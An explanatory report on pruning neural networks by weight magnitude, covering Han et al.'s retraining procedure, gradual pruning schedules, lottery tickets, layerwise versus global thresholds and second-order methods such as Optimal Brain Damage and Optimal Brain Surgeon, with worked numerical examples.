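# Choosing Which Neural Network Connections to Keep by Weight Magnitude

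## What it means to prune connections by size

Pruning a neural network means removing some of its adjustable numbers, usually after training, in the hope that the smaller network will do the job almost as well. Researchers have done this since the late 1980s. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, sets the numbers nearest to zero to exactly zero and keeps the rest. It needs no data and very little computation, and it works surprisingly often. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers in *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* and found few consistent results in the field, but one was that magnitude pruning shrinks networks a great deal without reducing accuracy.

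The usual explanation for keeping the largest connections is that training makes the important ones large. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "important" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

### One small network

LeNet-300-100 is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Pruning researchers have used it for years, and it is small enough to describe completely. Its input is a 28 by 28 pixel image, represented as 784 numbers. These feed into a first layer of 300 units, which feeds into a second layer of 100 units, which feeds into ten output units, one for each digit.

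Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. For a whole layer the arithmetic is

y = φ(Wx + b)

where x is the list of incoming numbers, b the biases, φ the nonlinear function, and W a table of weights with one row for each receiving unit and one column for each sending unit. Every entry of W is one connection. The layers are fully connected, meaning that each unit has a connection to every unit in the layer before, and the weights add up quickly: 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 266,200. The magnitude of a weight is its absolute value, so −0.9 counts as larger than 0.6.

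The weights start as small random numbers. Training then lowers the loss, a single number for how far the network's answers on the training examples are from the right ones. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss L with respect to each weight w and takes a small step downhill, with step size η:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Many training recipes add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step:

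w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w

where λ sets the strength of the decay. A weight that the loss does not hold in place drifts towards zero, and a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it outwards. Decay therefore does some of the sorting before anyone prunes. *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature* (2026) compares image networks trained with decay strengths of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, and magnitude pruning worked substantially better at the stronger settings. Spare capacity seems to matter too. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), weight size was a weak guide to a unit's importance in networks only just big enough for their task, and a better guide in networks with units to spare. So the link between size and importance, where it exists, is partly a product of how someone built and trained the network.

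### Masks and sparsity

A mask is a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as the weights. Multiplying the two entry by entry (the symbol is ⊙) keeps a weight where the mask has a one and deletes it where the mask has a zero. Here magnitude pruning removes the five smallest of nine weights:

```
      weights W             mask M          pruned M ⊙ W

  0.80  -0.10   0.30       1  0  0        0.80   0      0
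  0.05   0.20  -0.90       0  0  1        0      0     -0.90
 -0.40   0.02   0.60       1  0  1       -0.40   0      0.60
```

Sparsity is the fraction of the original weights that have been removed, in this case 5/9, or about 56%. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) uses the word for the fraction that remains, so its 25% is 75% in the more common usage, which the rest of this report uses.

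The middle column of the pruned table is empty. If that column holds a hidden unit's outgoing weights, the unit no longer sends anything forward, and the weights leading into it have no effect, however large they are. Alvarez (2024), in *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning*, points out that one can delete these incoming weights without changing any prediction.

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights wherever they are in the network. Structured pruning removes whole units, whole filters (the small pattern detectors of an image network) or, in a language model, whole attention heads. In the example, it would delete the entire middle column, leaving an ordinary table with three rows, two columns and no zeros. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise that keeps exactly two weights in every group of four. Most of the evidence on weight size concerns unstructured pruning, because only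 that method keeps or removes each connection according to its own magnitude.

### Why prune at all

The original practical reasons for pruning were to save storage and energy. Han, Pool and colleagues wanted large networks to run on phones, and their 2015 paper, *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, did much to revive the method. On the chips they considered, fetching a 32-bit number from off-chip memory took 640 picojoules, compared with 5 from on-chip memory and 3.7 for a multiplication. A network with a billion connections running 20 times a second would use 12.8 watts for memory access alone. Pruning cut LeNet-300-100 from 267,000 parameters to 22,000 with no rise in error, and made their larger image networks small enough to fit in on-chip memory. Recording the positions of the surviving weights added only 15.6% to the storage.

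Making a pruned network faster is harder. A graphics processor multiplies dense tables of numbers extremely fast because every number is in a predictable place. To skip scattered zeros, it must store the position of each surviving weight, look it up, and fetch data from irregular places in memory. At 50% sparsity, if a position takes as many bits as a weight, the pruned table takes up as much memory as the full one. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues, 2025) describes existing hardware support, which handles the regular 2:4 pattern at nearly twice the dense rate but does not help with irregular zeros. According to *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), the overhead often outweighs the arithmetic saved at the moderate sparsity typical of language models.

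Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, found that at around 50% unstructured sparsity, every earlier sparse routine for graphics processors ran slower than dense multiplication. Their routine is the first to run faster on processors with high-bandwidth memory, which it does by packing most of the scattered weights into 2:4 form and handling the rest separately. It is faster when a model generates text in small batches, but dense multiplication is still faster when the model processes a long prompt. Removing half the weights reduced memory use for a language model of 30 billion parameters by only about 21%. Maroudis and Xydis (2025), in *Neural expressiveness for beyond importance model compression*, recount how difficulties of this kind pushed much of the field towards structured pruning.

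Another reason to prune does not depend on hardware. If a network keeps its accuracy after losing nine tenths of its connections, the remaining tenth may show what the network learned. In the first layer of LeNet-300-100, for instance, Han and colleagues found that the surviving connections clustered on the centre of the image, where the digits are. Interpreting a pruned network this way assumes that the pruning rule kept the right connections.

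### Three senses of importance

A connection can matter in the following ways:

- Harm on removal: how much the loss rises when the weight goes to zero and nothing else changes.
- Harm after retraining: how much of that rise remains once the surviving weights have trained further and had a chance to compensate.
- Usefulness for training alone: how much the connection helps when the small network trains by itself from its starting values, with the removed connections absent throughout. This is what Frankle and Carbin's lottery-ticket experiments measure.

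Two duplicate connections to a unit can end training with very different weights. Suppose both inputs are always 1, the unit should output 1, and its actual output is ReLU(w₁ + w₂). Let w₁ start at 0.5 and w₂ at −0.2, and train them by gradient descent on the squared error, with no weight decay. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so each rises by 0.35, to 0.85 and 0.15, at which point the output is correct. Without further training, removing the first connection would lower the output to 0.15, while removing the second would lower it to 0.85.

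| Missing connection | Loss right after removal | Loss after retraining the other | Loss if the other trains alone from its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (ends at 0.85) | 0.72 | 0 | 1 |
| w₂ (ends at 0.15) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the large weight does serious damage, but retraining repairs it completely because the small weight is positive by then and can grow from 0.15 to 1. If the small weight has to learn alone from −0.2, the ReLU outputs zero, the slope is zero, and the weight never moves. The large connection is therefore important if the network isn't retrained after pruning, unimportant if it is, and necessary if the small weight is to learn from its starting value. Had both weights started out positive, either could have learned the task without the other. Retraining can make up for the loss of either weight but not both, so the importance of a group of connections is not the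 sum of their individual scores.

Real networks show the same gap between damage before and after retraining. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) trained about 37,000 models, mostly removing whole filters. For each of many random choices of what to remove, they recorded the training loss immediately afterwards and the test accuracy after retraining. If lower loss always led to higher accuracy, the rank correlation between the two would be −1. On a toy digit network with half of one layer removed, the correlation was moderate, between −0.51 and −0.60, but on three standard image networks it was 0.02, 0.01 and 0.19. In one of them, VGG19, 71% of the random choices gave higher accuracy after retraining than the choice that had hurt the training loss least. For individual weights, *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) similarly reports that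 a rule that better preserves the loss at the moment of pruning does not necessarily give a better network after retraining. Experiments that measure a connection's importance before retraining are therefore poor evidence of its importance afterwards, and vice versa.

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) also measure and report three things separately: the effect of removing a weight, the effect of disturbing it, and the loss of accuracy that remains after retraining.

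### The claim, and the control it needs

Pruning by size assumes that a connection's weight magnitude after training reflects its importance. Han and colleagues rely on this assumption when they treat the first round of training as a way to learn which connections matter, then discard the connections with low weights. Chen and colleagues describe the assumption as common but say few studies have checked it.

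Deleting a weight w changes the receiving unit's total by w times the incoming number, so if all the incoming numbers are of similar size, deleting the smallest weights disturbs the totals least. But incoming numbers differ in size, and the loss may be very sensitive to one unit's total and barely affected by another's. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) adds that in many networks one can rescale a layer's weights without changing what the network computes, yet doing so changes how the weights rank by magnitude. Older methods tried to estimate the rise in loss from deleting a weight directly from the loss's curvature, partly because a small weight can be necessary for low error.

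People tend to conflate the claim that small weights are expendable with the claim that large weights are all needed. Pruning by size requires only the first to be true, and a network could easily have expendable weights of every size.

Evidence on magnitude pruning comes from mathematical theory, experiments that remove or disturb weights of different sizes, comparisons between pruning rules, attempts to train the surviving connections alone, and examinations of what pruned networks have kept. Nearly all the experiments need the same control, which is random pruning at equal sparsity. If a network loses half its weights by magnitude and retrains to its old accuracy, it may have had so many more weights than it needed that it would have recovered from almost any cut of that size. The evidence for magnitude is how much better it does than removing the same number of weights at random. Blalock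 and colleagues found that many pruning methods beat random removal when the cut is deep, but not always when it is light, so success at low sparsity is weak evidence for the rule used.

Comparing against a random mask with the same overall sparsity may still not be a close enough match. When Han and colleagues pruned LeNet-300-100 to 8% of its weights, they kept 26% of the small output layer, or about 260 connections. A random mask that keeps 8% of every layer leaves that layer with about 80. If the random network then does worse, the cause could be too few output connections rather than which individual weights survived. A stricter control randomly removes as many weights from each layer as the rule being tested does.

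*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a study that deletes 1,000 chosen weights from language models. Its random control sorts each weight matrix into ten bands by magnitude and draws as many weights from each band as the targeted set contains, so the two sets differ only in which particular weights they include. This is a good way to test whether something about a weight other than its size matters. A test of magnitude itself can remove the same number of weights from each matrix in both sets, but it has to let their magnitudes differ.

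## The two procedures: keeping trained weights, and resetting them to find lottery tickets

After removing a network's smallest weights, one has to choose starting values for the remaining weights before training again. Han and colleagues keep the trained values, while Frankle and Carbin reset the weights to the random values they had before training. Both keep the connections whose weights have the largest magnitude at the end of training. Keeping the trained values tests how much harm from the removal remains after retraining, while resetting them tests whether the remaining connections can learn the task without the removed ones.

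### Train, prune, retrain

The procedure that Han and colleagues published in 2015 has four steps:

1. Train the full network in the usual way. The aim is to learn which connections matter, and the weights' values are still provisional.
2. In each layer, remove every weight whose magnitude is below q × σ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and q is a number the user sets, called the quality parameter.
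3. Retrain the surviving weights from their trained values, at a lower learning rate (the step size η). This was a tenth of the original rate for LeNet-300-100 and a hundredth for AlexNet, an image network with 61 million weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to remove more.

The nine weights in the earlier 3 by 3 example have a standard deviation of about 0.48. A quality parameter of 0.7 puts the threshold at 0.34 and removes the same five weights as before, while a parameter of 1 would also remove the weight of −0.40. The number of weights removed depends on their distribution. If a layer's weights followed a bell curve centred on zero, a parameter of 1 would remove 68% of them, and 1.64 would remove 90%.

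Some layers tolerate pruning much better than others. Han and colleagues pruned AlexNet one layer at a time and measured how fast accuracy fell. The first layer was the most sensitive, so they gave it the lowest threshold. It may be sensitive because it receives only three colour channels and so has little redundancy.

They keep the trained values in step 3 because the parts of a trained network depend on one another. Gradient descent finds a good solution when all the layers learn together, but may not find one again if some layers go back to random values. They also retrain AlexNet in parts, because errors are hard to repair through many layers at once. They hold the convolutional layers (the ones made of filters) fixed while they retrain the fully connected layers, and then do the reverse.

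The kind of weight decay used in training also affects accuracy after pruning. The decay described earlier is L2 regularisation, which shrinks each weight by a fixed fraction. L1 regularisation shrinks each weight by a fixed amount, which leaves more weights close to zero. L1 gave better accuracy immediately after pruning, but L2 gave better accuracy after retraining, so the better choice depends on whether the network will be retrained.

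Retraining needs a further adjustment if the network uses dropout, a technique that switches off a random share of the units at each training step to prevent overfitting. A pruned network has less capacity to overfit, so it needs less dropout. The number of connections in a layer grows roughly with the square of the number of units, and Han and colleagues therefore scale the dropout rate by a square root:

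D_r = D_o √(C_r / C_o)

where D_o and D_r are the original and retraining rates, and C_o and C_r count the layer's connections before and after pruning. If 9% of the connections survive, a dropout rate of 50% falls to 15%.

If pruning leaves a unit with no outgoing connections, the unit can be removed along with the weights leading into it. Retraining does much of this automatically, because the slope for those weights is zero and weight decay shrinks them toward zero. Han and colleagues say that a unit with no incoming connections can also be removed. Such a unit may still output a constant that depends on its bias, but one can add the constant's effect to the biases of the next layer and then delete the unit.

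Repeating the cycle on AlexNet raised the reduction possible without losing accuracy from fivefold to ninefold. The process is slow, however, as AlexNet took 75 hours to train and another 173 hours to retrain. Han and colleagues also tried removing weights at random with a probability that depended on their magnitude, but this worked less well than a strict cutoff.

### Pruning during a single training run

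Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, avoid the repeated cycles by pruning while the network trains. Every Δt training steps, their software sorts the weights in each layer by magnitude and masks enough of the smallest to reach a target sparsity, which rises over time:

s_t = s_f + (s_i − s_f)(1 − (t − t₀)/(nΔt))³

Here s_i is the initial sparsity (usually zero), s_f the final sparsity, t₀ the step at which pruning begins, and n the number of pruning steps. The fraction (t − t₀)/(nΔt) runs from 0 to 1 over the pruning period. For a network going from 0 to 90% sparsity, the sparsity halfway through this period is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5³ = 0.7875.

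| Share of the pruning period elapsed | Sparsity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| One quarter | 52.0% |
| One half | 78.75% |
| Three quarters | 88.6% |
| All | 90% |

The schedule removes more than half of all the weights in the first quarter of the pruning period and only 1.4% of all the weights in the last quarter. The reasoning is that redundant connections are plentiful at first and scarce later. Once the network reaches its final sparsity, the mask stays fixed and training continues.

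Zhu and Gupta found that the interval Δt hardly mattered between 100 and 1,000 steps, but the timing of pruning did. Most training recipes lower the learning rate during training. If pruning happens when the rate is already tiny, the surviving weights cannot change enough to make up for the ones removed. If it happens when the rate is very high, the weights have not yet settled, and their magnitudes are a poor guide to which weights to keep. With well-chosen timing, a network can recover from a severe loss of accuracy. While Zhu and Gupta were pruning one image network to 87.5% sparsity, its accuracy nearly collapsed at one point, then recovered almost as quickly. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, report a similar effect of timing for ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights. Their best runs finished pruning before the second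 scheduled drop in the learning rate.

Researchers still use the cubic curve for language models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) adopts it as a compromise between cutting suddenly, which can destroy what the model learned earlier, and cutting very slowly, which keeps disturbing training. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) makes 32 cuts along the same curve and trains for longer after each one, from 8 steps after the first to 248 after the last. *The Journey Matters* (2025) compares 80 schedules for pruning during a language model's original training and finds that starting after 25% of the computation and finishing at 75% gives close to the lowest loss.

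### Letting removed connections return

In the Han procedure, a removed weight never comes back. Guo, Yao and Chen (2016), in *Dynamic Network Surgery for Efficient DNNs*, object that a connection may be redundant only because others do the same job, and may become crucial once those others are gone. In the earlier example, either of the two duplicate connections can be removed, but not both. If the rule removes the wrong one, or both, the procedure can't correct the mistake because its mask is permanent.

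Their solution is to keep a stored value for every masked weight and go on training it. The network computes its output with the masked weight at zero, but the update for the stored value uses the slope of the loss at the masked connection:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂(m w)

where m is the weight's mask entry. If the loss would fall were the connection to come back, its stored value grows. Once the magnitude passes an upper threshold, the connection rejoins the network, which Guo and colleagues call splicing.

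Suppose a connection has an input of 1 and should produce an output of 0.5, and the rule removes it early in training when its weight is only 0.1. The output is then 0, the squared error is 0.25, and the slope of the error with respect to the weight is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the stored weight rises to 0.2 and then to 0.3. If the upper threshold is 0.25, the connection returns after the second step, and training can then move its weight to 0.5. Under a permanent mask, the error would stay at 0.25 unless another connection compensated.

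The method removes a weight only when its magnitude falls below the lower threshold, and leaves its status unchanged between the lower and upper thresholds, so that small fluctuations do not switch connections on and off. It also updates the mask less often as training goes on. Guo and colleagues illustrate the benefit on a toy network of 21 connections that learns the exclusive-or function (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Their method removed 40% of the weights and kept three hidden units, after restoring some connections it had cut by mistake. They estimate that pruning by the initial trained magnitudes alone would probably have kept four hidden units. On AlexNet, the process took 700,000 training steps, compared with 4.8 million for the Han procedure.

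It is not entirely clear whether Zhu and Gupta's gradual method also lets removed weights return. Their paper states that masked weights receive no updates, but Gale and colleagues, who used the published software, describe the method as letting these weights reactivate. This affects how to interpret experiments with that software, because the random control that Gale and colleagues built from it does not let removed weights return. The control therefore differs from their magnitude pruning in more than which weights are removed.

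### Finding lottery tickets

All the methods so far end with weights that learned, at least for a time, alongside the connections that pruning later removed. Frankle and Carbin wanted to know whether the small network could have learned without them. Their procedure, iterative magnitude pruning, goes as follows:

1. Give the full network random starting weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train the network to completion.
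3. Remove the smallest 20% of the remaining weights.
4. Return every surviving weight to its value in θ₀.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the smaller network until it is sparse enough.

In the lottery ticket procedure, a weight that starts at 0.05 and trains to 0.8 is kept but reset to 0.05, while one that starts at −0.3 and trains to 0.01 is pruned. Only the mask carries over from one round to the next, whereas the Han procedure also carries over the trained values of the surviving weights. The result is a subnetwork m ⊙ θ₀ with untrained weights. It is a winning ticket if, when trained again, it matches the full network's accuracy in no more steps.

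One could also keep the trained weights between pruning rounds and reset them only once, at the end. Frankle and Carbin compared this with resetting in every round on LeNet-300-100 and three small convolutional networks. The subnetworks found by resetting in every round stayed accurate and learned quickly down to smaller sizes than those found by resetting once.

Resetting the remaining weights to their initial values often fails in deeper networks, so in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) reset them to values from early in training. They train the full network for k steps and save its weights, W_k. They then train it to the last step, T, remove the smallest weights, rewind the survivors to W_k, and repeat. In their experiments, k was between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training. The version in their later paper, *Linear Mode Connectivity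 and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), is now standard. There they call a subnetwork that reaches full accuracy "matching" instead of a "winning ticket", because the weights at step k are no longer random starting values.

Rewinding usually changes the learning rate as well as the weights, because training resumes from an earlier point in the schedule. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, separate the two. One of their image networks, ResNet-56, trains for 182 epochs (passes through the training data). The learning rate is 0.1 until epoch 91, 0.01 until epoch 136, and 0.001 from then on. If one prunes this network and then retrains it for 90 epochs, the options are:

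| Method | Surviving weights start from | Learning rate during retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Their final values | 0.001 throughout |
| Weight rewinding | Their values at epoch 92 | 0.01 for 44 epochs, then 0.001 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | Their final values | 0.01 for 44 epochs, then 0.001 |

If weight rewinding beats fine-tuning, the cause could be the earlier weights or the higher learning rate. Renda and colleagues introduced learning-rate rewinding, which tests the effect of the higher learning rate without resetting the weights to their earlier values.

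### What the rounds cost

Each round of iterative magnitude pruning keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so n rounds leave 0.8ⁿ of the original weights. Every round needs a full training run to produce the magnitudes for ranking, and the final subnetwork needs one more to learn the task.

| Rounds | Weights left | Full training runs, including the last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8³ = 51% | 4 |
| 7 | 0.8⁷ = 21% | 8 |
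| 15 | 0.8¹⁵ = 3.5% | 16 |

The sizes Frankle and Carbin report for LeNet-300-100 are slightly larger (3.6% after 15 rounds, for example) because they pruned the output layer at half the rate of the other layers. They trained this network for 50,000 steps per run, so 16 runs take 800,000 steps.

Rewinding saves very little training, since only the first k steps happen just once. The total is k + (n + 1)(T − k) steps. For ResNet-20, a small image network that trains for 63,000 steps, eight rounds of pruning leave 16.8% of the weights. With k at 500, finding and training the subnetwork takes 563,000 steps, about nine times as many as training the full network.

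This quickly becomes impractical on larger networks. Frankle and Carbin needed 15 to 30 consecutive runs for each experiment on their deeper networks, and shortened one training schedule to make that possible. For the networks they trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, Frankle and colleagues did all the pruning at once instead of in rounds. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) argues that so much retraining defeats the original purpose of lottery tickets, which was to reduce the computation needed for training. That is a fair objection to using the procedure to save computation, but not to using it as an experiment. The extra training also matters less if the network has to train repeatedly anyway. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) adds the pruning rounds to active learning, in which a network retrains each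 time people label a new batch of examples for it.

### One threshold per layer, or one for the whole network

"Remove the smallest weights" can mean the smallest in each layer or the smallest anywhere. Take a network with four weights in layer A and six in layer B:

- Layer A: 0.9, −0.7, 0.5, 0.4
- Layer B: 0.6, −0.3, 0.25, 0.2, −0.1, 0.05

| Rule | Layer A keeps | Layer B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Remove half of each layer | 0.9, −0.7 | 0.6, −0.3, 0.25 |
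| Remove half of all weights, wherever they are | 0.9, −0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Remove weights below 0.8 standard deviations of their layer | 0.9, −0.7, 0.5 | 0.6, −0.3, 0.25 |

The five weights the global rule removes all come from layer B, because the weights there are generally smaller. Whether this is sensible depends on why they are smaller. If the units between the layers use ReLU, dividing layer A's weights and biases by 4 and multiplying layer B's weights by 4 leaves the network's output unchanged. But layer A's largest weight is then 0.225, and the global rule removes all of layer A and the smallest weight in layer B, so the output no longer depends on the input. Both per-layer rules still remove the same connections as before, because rescaling a layer doesn't change the order of its weights or their sizes relative to the layer's standard deviation.

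Yet removing the same share of weights from every layer has a serious drawback when layers differ greatly in size. In VGG-19, another image network, the first layer has 1,728 weights and the last convolutional layer has 2.35 million. At 98.5% sparsity in every layer, the first would keep only 26 weights. Frankle and Carbin suspected that such small layers become bottlenecks, so they pruned their deeper networks globally, using a single threshold across layers. On VGG-19, they found winning tickets with as few as 1.5% of the weights remaining when they pruned globally, compared with 6.9% when they pruned every layer at the same rate.

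Gale and colleagues found the same problem in ResNet-50, whose first layer kept only 188 weights at 98% sparsity. They manually exempted that layer from pruning and limited the last layer to 80% sparsity. So two studies that report "magnitude pruning" at 95% sparsity may have kept quite different connections.

### A single-run method from 2026

Qureshi, Benhidour and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning*, offer a one-run alternative to the lottery-ticket procedure. It is a close relative of the gradual method, with a straight line in place of the cubic curve:

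s_t = s_i + (s_f − s_i)(t − t_start)/(t_end − t_start)

where t now counts epochs. At the start of each epoch in the pruning period, the method pools the magnitudes of all the active weights in the network and finds the global threshold that gives the new sparsity. Going from 40% to 41% sparsity, for example, means removing one in sixty of the weights still active. The method then multiplies the new mask by the old one, so a removed connection can never return.

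In each training step, it applies the mask to the weights before the network computes its output, to the slopes, and to the weights again after the update. The final masking is needed because many training algorithms use momentum, which moves each weight partly according to its past slopes. Without that masking, a weight that had just been set to zero would move away from zero even if its current slope were zero.

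Training can include an unpruned warm-up before pruning and a period with a fixed mask after it. VGG-19 trains without pruning for about ten epochs, starts pruning at 50% sparsity, reaches 98% by epoch 300, and then trains for another 100 epochs with the mask fixed. ResNet-18 has neither period, and its sparsity rises from 0 to 72.9% over all 200 epochs. Halfway through, it is 36% sparse, whereas the cubic curve would have reached 64%.

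The linear schedule gives the network more time with most of its weights, but it makes cuts of the same size until the end, when the learning rate is close to zero. Zhu and Gupta had warned against this. It did little harm here, as a polynomial schedule scored only 0.23 percentage points higher. Qureshi and colleagues kept the linear schedule for its simplicity.

Although they compare their results with lottery tickets, their method never resets a weight to an earlier value. The remaining weights train for much of the run alongside connections that are later removed. High final accuracy is therefore evidence that the network can do without those connections after training with them, as in the Han procedure, but not that the remaining weights could have been trained successfully on their own.

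### What each procedure claims

Han and colleagues claim that the large trained weights, after some retraining, are enough to perform the full network's task. They advise against giving the remaining connections new random values, and they don't claim that those connections could have learned the task from scratch.

Suppose the full network reaches its lowest loss on held-out data at step j, with test accuracy a. Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis is that some mask m keeps only a small fraction of the weights, yet m ⊙ θ₀, trained alone, reaches its own lowest loss by step j with test accuracy of at least a. The claim is weaker with rewinding. In the 2019 version by Frankle and colleagues, the subnetwork starts from W_k and must reach full accuracy in the remaining steps. The removed connections were present for the first k steps and helped shape the subnetwork's starting values,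 so the remaining connections can finish the training alone but may not be able to begin it alone.

The hypothesis is only that a suitable mask exists, and magnitude is just a way to look for one. Another rule might find a mask that works when magnitude doesn't. Even when magnitude does find one, many other masks of the same size might have worked equally well, including some that leave out the largest weights.

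## What theory says about weight size and importance

The harm from removing a weight depends on the weight's size and on how sensitive the loss is to it. Magnitude pruning uses only the size. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) also accounts for the sensitivity. It defines a weight's saliency as the increase in the loss from deleting that weight. Measuring this directly would mean deleting each weight in turn and rerunning the network, so the paper estimates it from the shape of the loss around the trained weights.

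### Estimating the damage from curvature

Suppose each weight w_i changes by a small amount δ_i. A Taylor expansion gives the change in the loss:

ΔL = Σ g_i δ_i + ½ Σ h_ii δ_i² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} h_ij δ_i δ_j + higher-order terms

Here g_i is the slope of the loss for weight i, and h_ii is its curvature, or how quickly that slope changes as the weight moves. The cross term h_ij is how much moving one weight changes the slope for another. The table of all these second derivatives is the Hessian, H. Le Cun and colleagues' digit network had 2,578 adjustable numbers, so its Hessian had over six million entries. They simplified the expansion with three assumptions:

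- Extremal: training has reached a local minimum of the loss, so every slope g_i is zero.
- Diagonal: deleting several weights does as much damage as the sum of deleting each one alone, so the cross terms drop out.
- Quadratic: the loss is close to a parabola all the way from the trained weight to zero, so the higher-order terms drop out.

Deleting weight k means setting δ_k = −w_k, which leaves

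s_k = ½ h_kk w_k²

If all the curvatures are equal, saliency depends only on the size of the weight, so ranking by magnitude gives the same order as ranking by saliency. Magnitude pruning therefore amounts to Optimal Brain Damage with equal curvature as a fourth assumption.

The assumption that curvatures are equal can fail badly. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of only 0.05. Magnitude pruning would remove the small weight first and do ten times as much damage. But the curvatures in this example differ by a factor of 1,000. A weight k times as large as another also has the larger saliency unless the smaller weight's curvature is more than k² times as large. If curvatures differ by at most a factor of four, magnitude can only misorder weights that are within a factor of two of each other.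 Magnitude can therefore be a reasonable guide even when curvatures are unequal, as long as the weights vary enough in size.

Le Cun and colleagues also show that, for a single training example, the curvature of the loss with respect to a weight is the square of the connection's input multiplied by the curvature of the loss with respect to the receiving unit's total input. Some scores for language models multiply a weight by the typical size of its input but don't include how sensitive the loss is to the unit's total input.

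On the digit network, deleting weights by saliency raised the training loss much less than deleting them by magnitude. Random deletion was far worse than either, with a curve that would not fit on the same graph, so magnitude was still quite informative about which weights mattered. The predicted loss matched the actual loss for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that, the prediction became less accurate because interactions between the deleted weights had more effect and the weights being deleted were large enough for the higher-order terms to matter.

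Weight decay makes magnitude a better measure of a weight's importance. It holds each weight slightly closer to zero than the loss alone would, so training settles where the slope of the loss is g_k = −λw_k instead of zero. Keeping the slope term in the expansion then gives a saliency of (λ + ½h_kk)w_k². The added term, λw_k², depends only on the weight's size. It adds little to the score of weights with high curvature but makes up nearly all of it when curvature is well below λ. Together with the way decay sorts weights during training, this helps explain why magnitude pruning works better with stronger decay.

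### Interactions between weights

The diagonal assumption breaks down when connections can stand in for one another. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), kept the whole Hessian and let the other weights adjust. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, looks for the cheapest change to all the weights that sets weight q to zero. The resulting rise in the loss and the change to the weights are

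L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q

where [H⁻¹]_qq is the q-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian and e_q is a list of zeros with a one in position q. If the cross terms are all zero, the score is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage.

For example, three weights might each have a curvature of 1. The first two receive nearly the same input, so their cross term is 0.9. The third has a cross term of 0 with each of them.

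| Weight | Optimal Brain Damage score | Optimal Brain Surgeon score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.095 |
| 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage both remove the weight of 0.5 first. Optimal Brain Surgeon removes the weight of 0.8 and raises its near-duplicate from 1.0 to 1.72 to compensate. Removing the near-duplicate as well would then increase the loss by 1.48, so the scores need recalculating after every deletion.

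Optimal Brain Damage estimates how much removing a weight would increase the loss. Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates how much of that increase would remain after ideal retraining, provided the loss stays close to quadratic. In this example, the two largest weights are the most important according to Optimal Brain Damage and the least important according to Optimal Brain Surgeon.

Hassibi and Stork found large cross terms in every problem they examined. In a nine-weight network that had learned the exclusive-or function, magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still compute the function, and retraining did not repair the other two. Hassibi and Stork called it "simply wishful thinking" to expect retraining to repair many wrong deletions. But a nine-weight network has almost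 no redundant weights, so it is close to the worst case for retraining. Han and colleagues later removed over 90% of LeNet-300-100's weights by magnitude and recovered its accuracy through retraining.

Optimal Brain Surgeon also requires a great deal of computation and memory for large networks. The full Hessian of LeNet-300-100 would have about 71 billion entries, and that network is tiny by current standards.

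### The scaling objection

A weight's size is also partly arbitrary. The earlier example rescaled two whole layers without changing the network's output, and the same can be done with a single ReLU unit. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output the same but can change how the network's weights rank by magnitude.

Using a separate threshold for each layer protects against rescaling a whole layer, but not against rescaling individual units. Suppose unit A has incoming weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and unit B has incoming weights of 0.3 and 0.2 and an outgoing weight of 0.7. Removing the smaller half of the incoming weights disconnects B. Multiplying B's incoming weights by 10, to 3 and 2, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, to 0.07, makes the same rule disconnect A instead. The saliency from Optimal Brain Damage does not change,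 because B's incoming weights become 10 times larger and their curvatures 100 times smaller.

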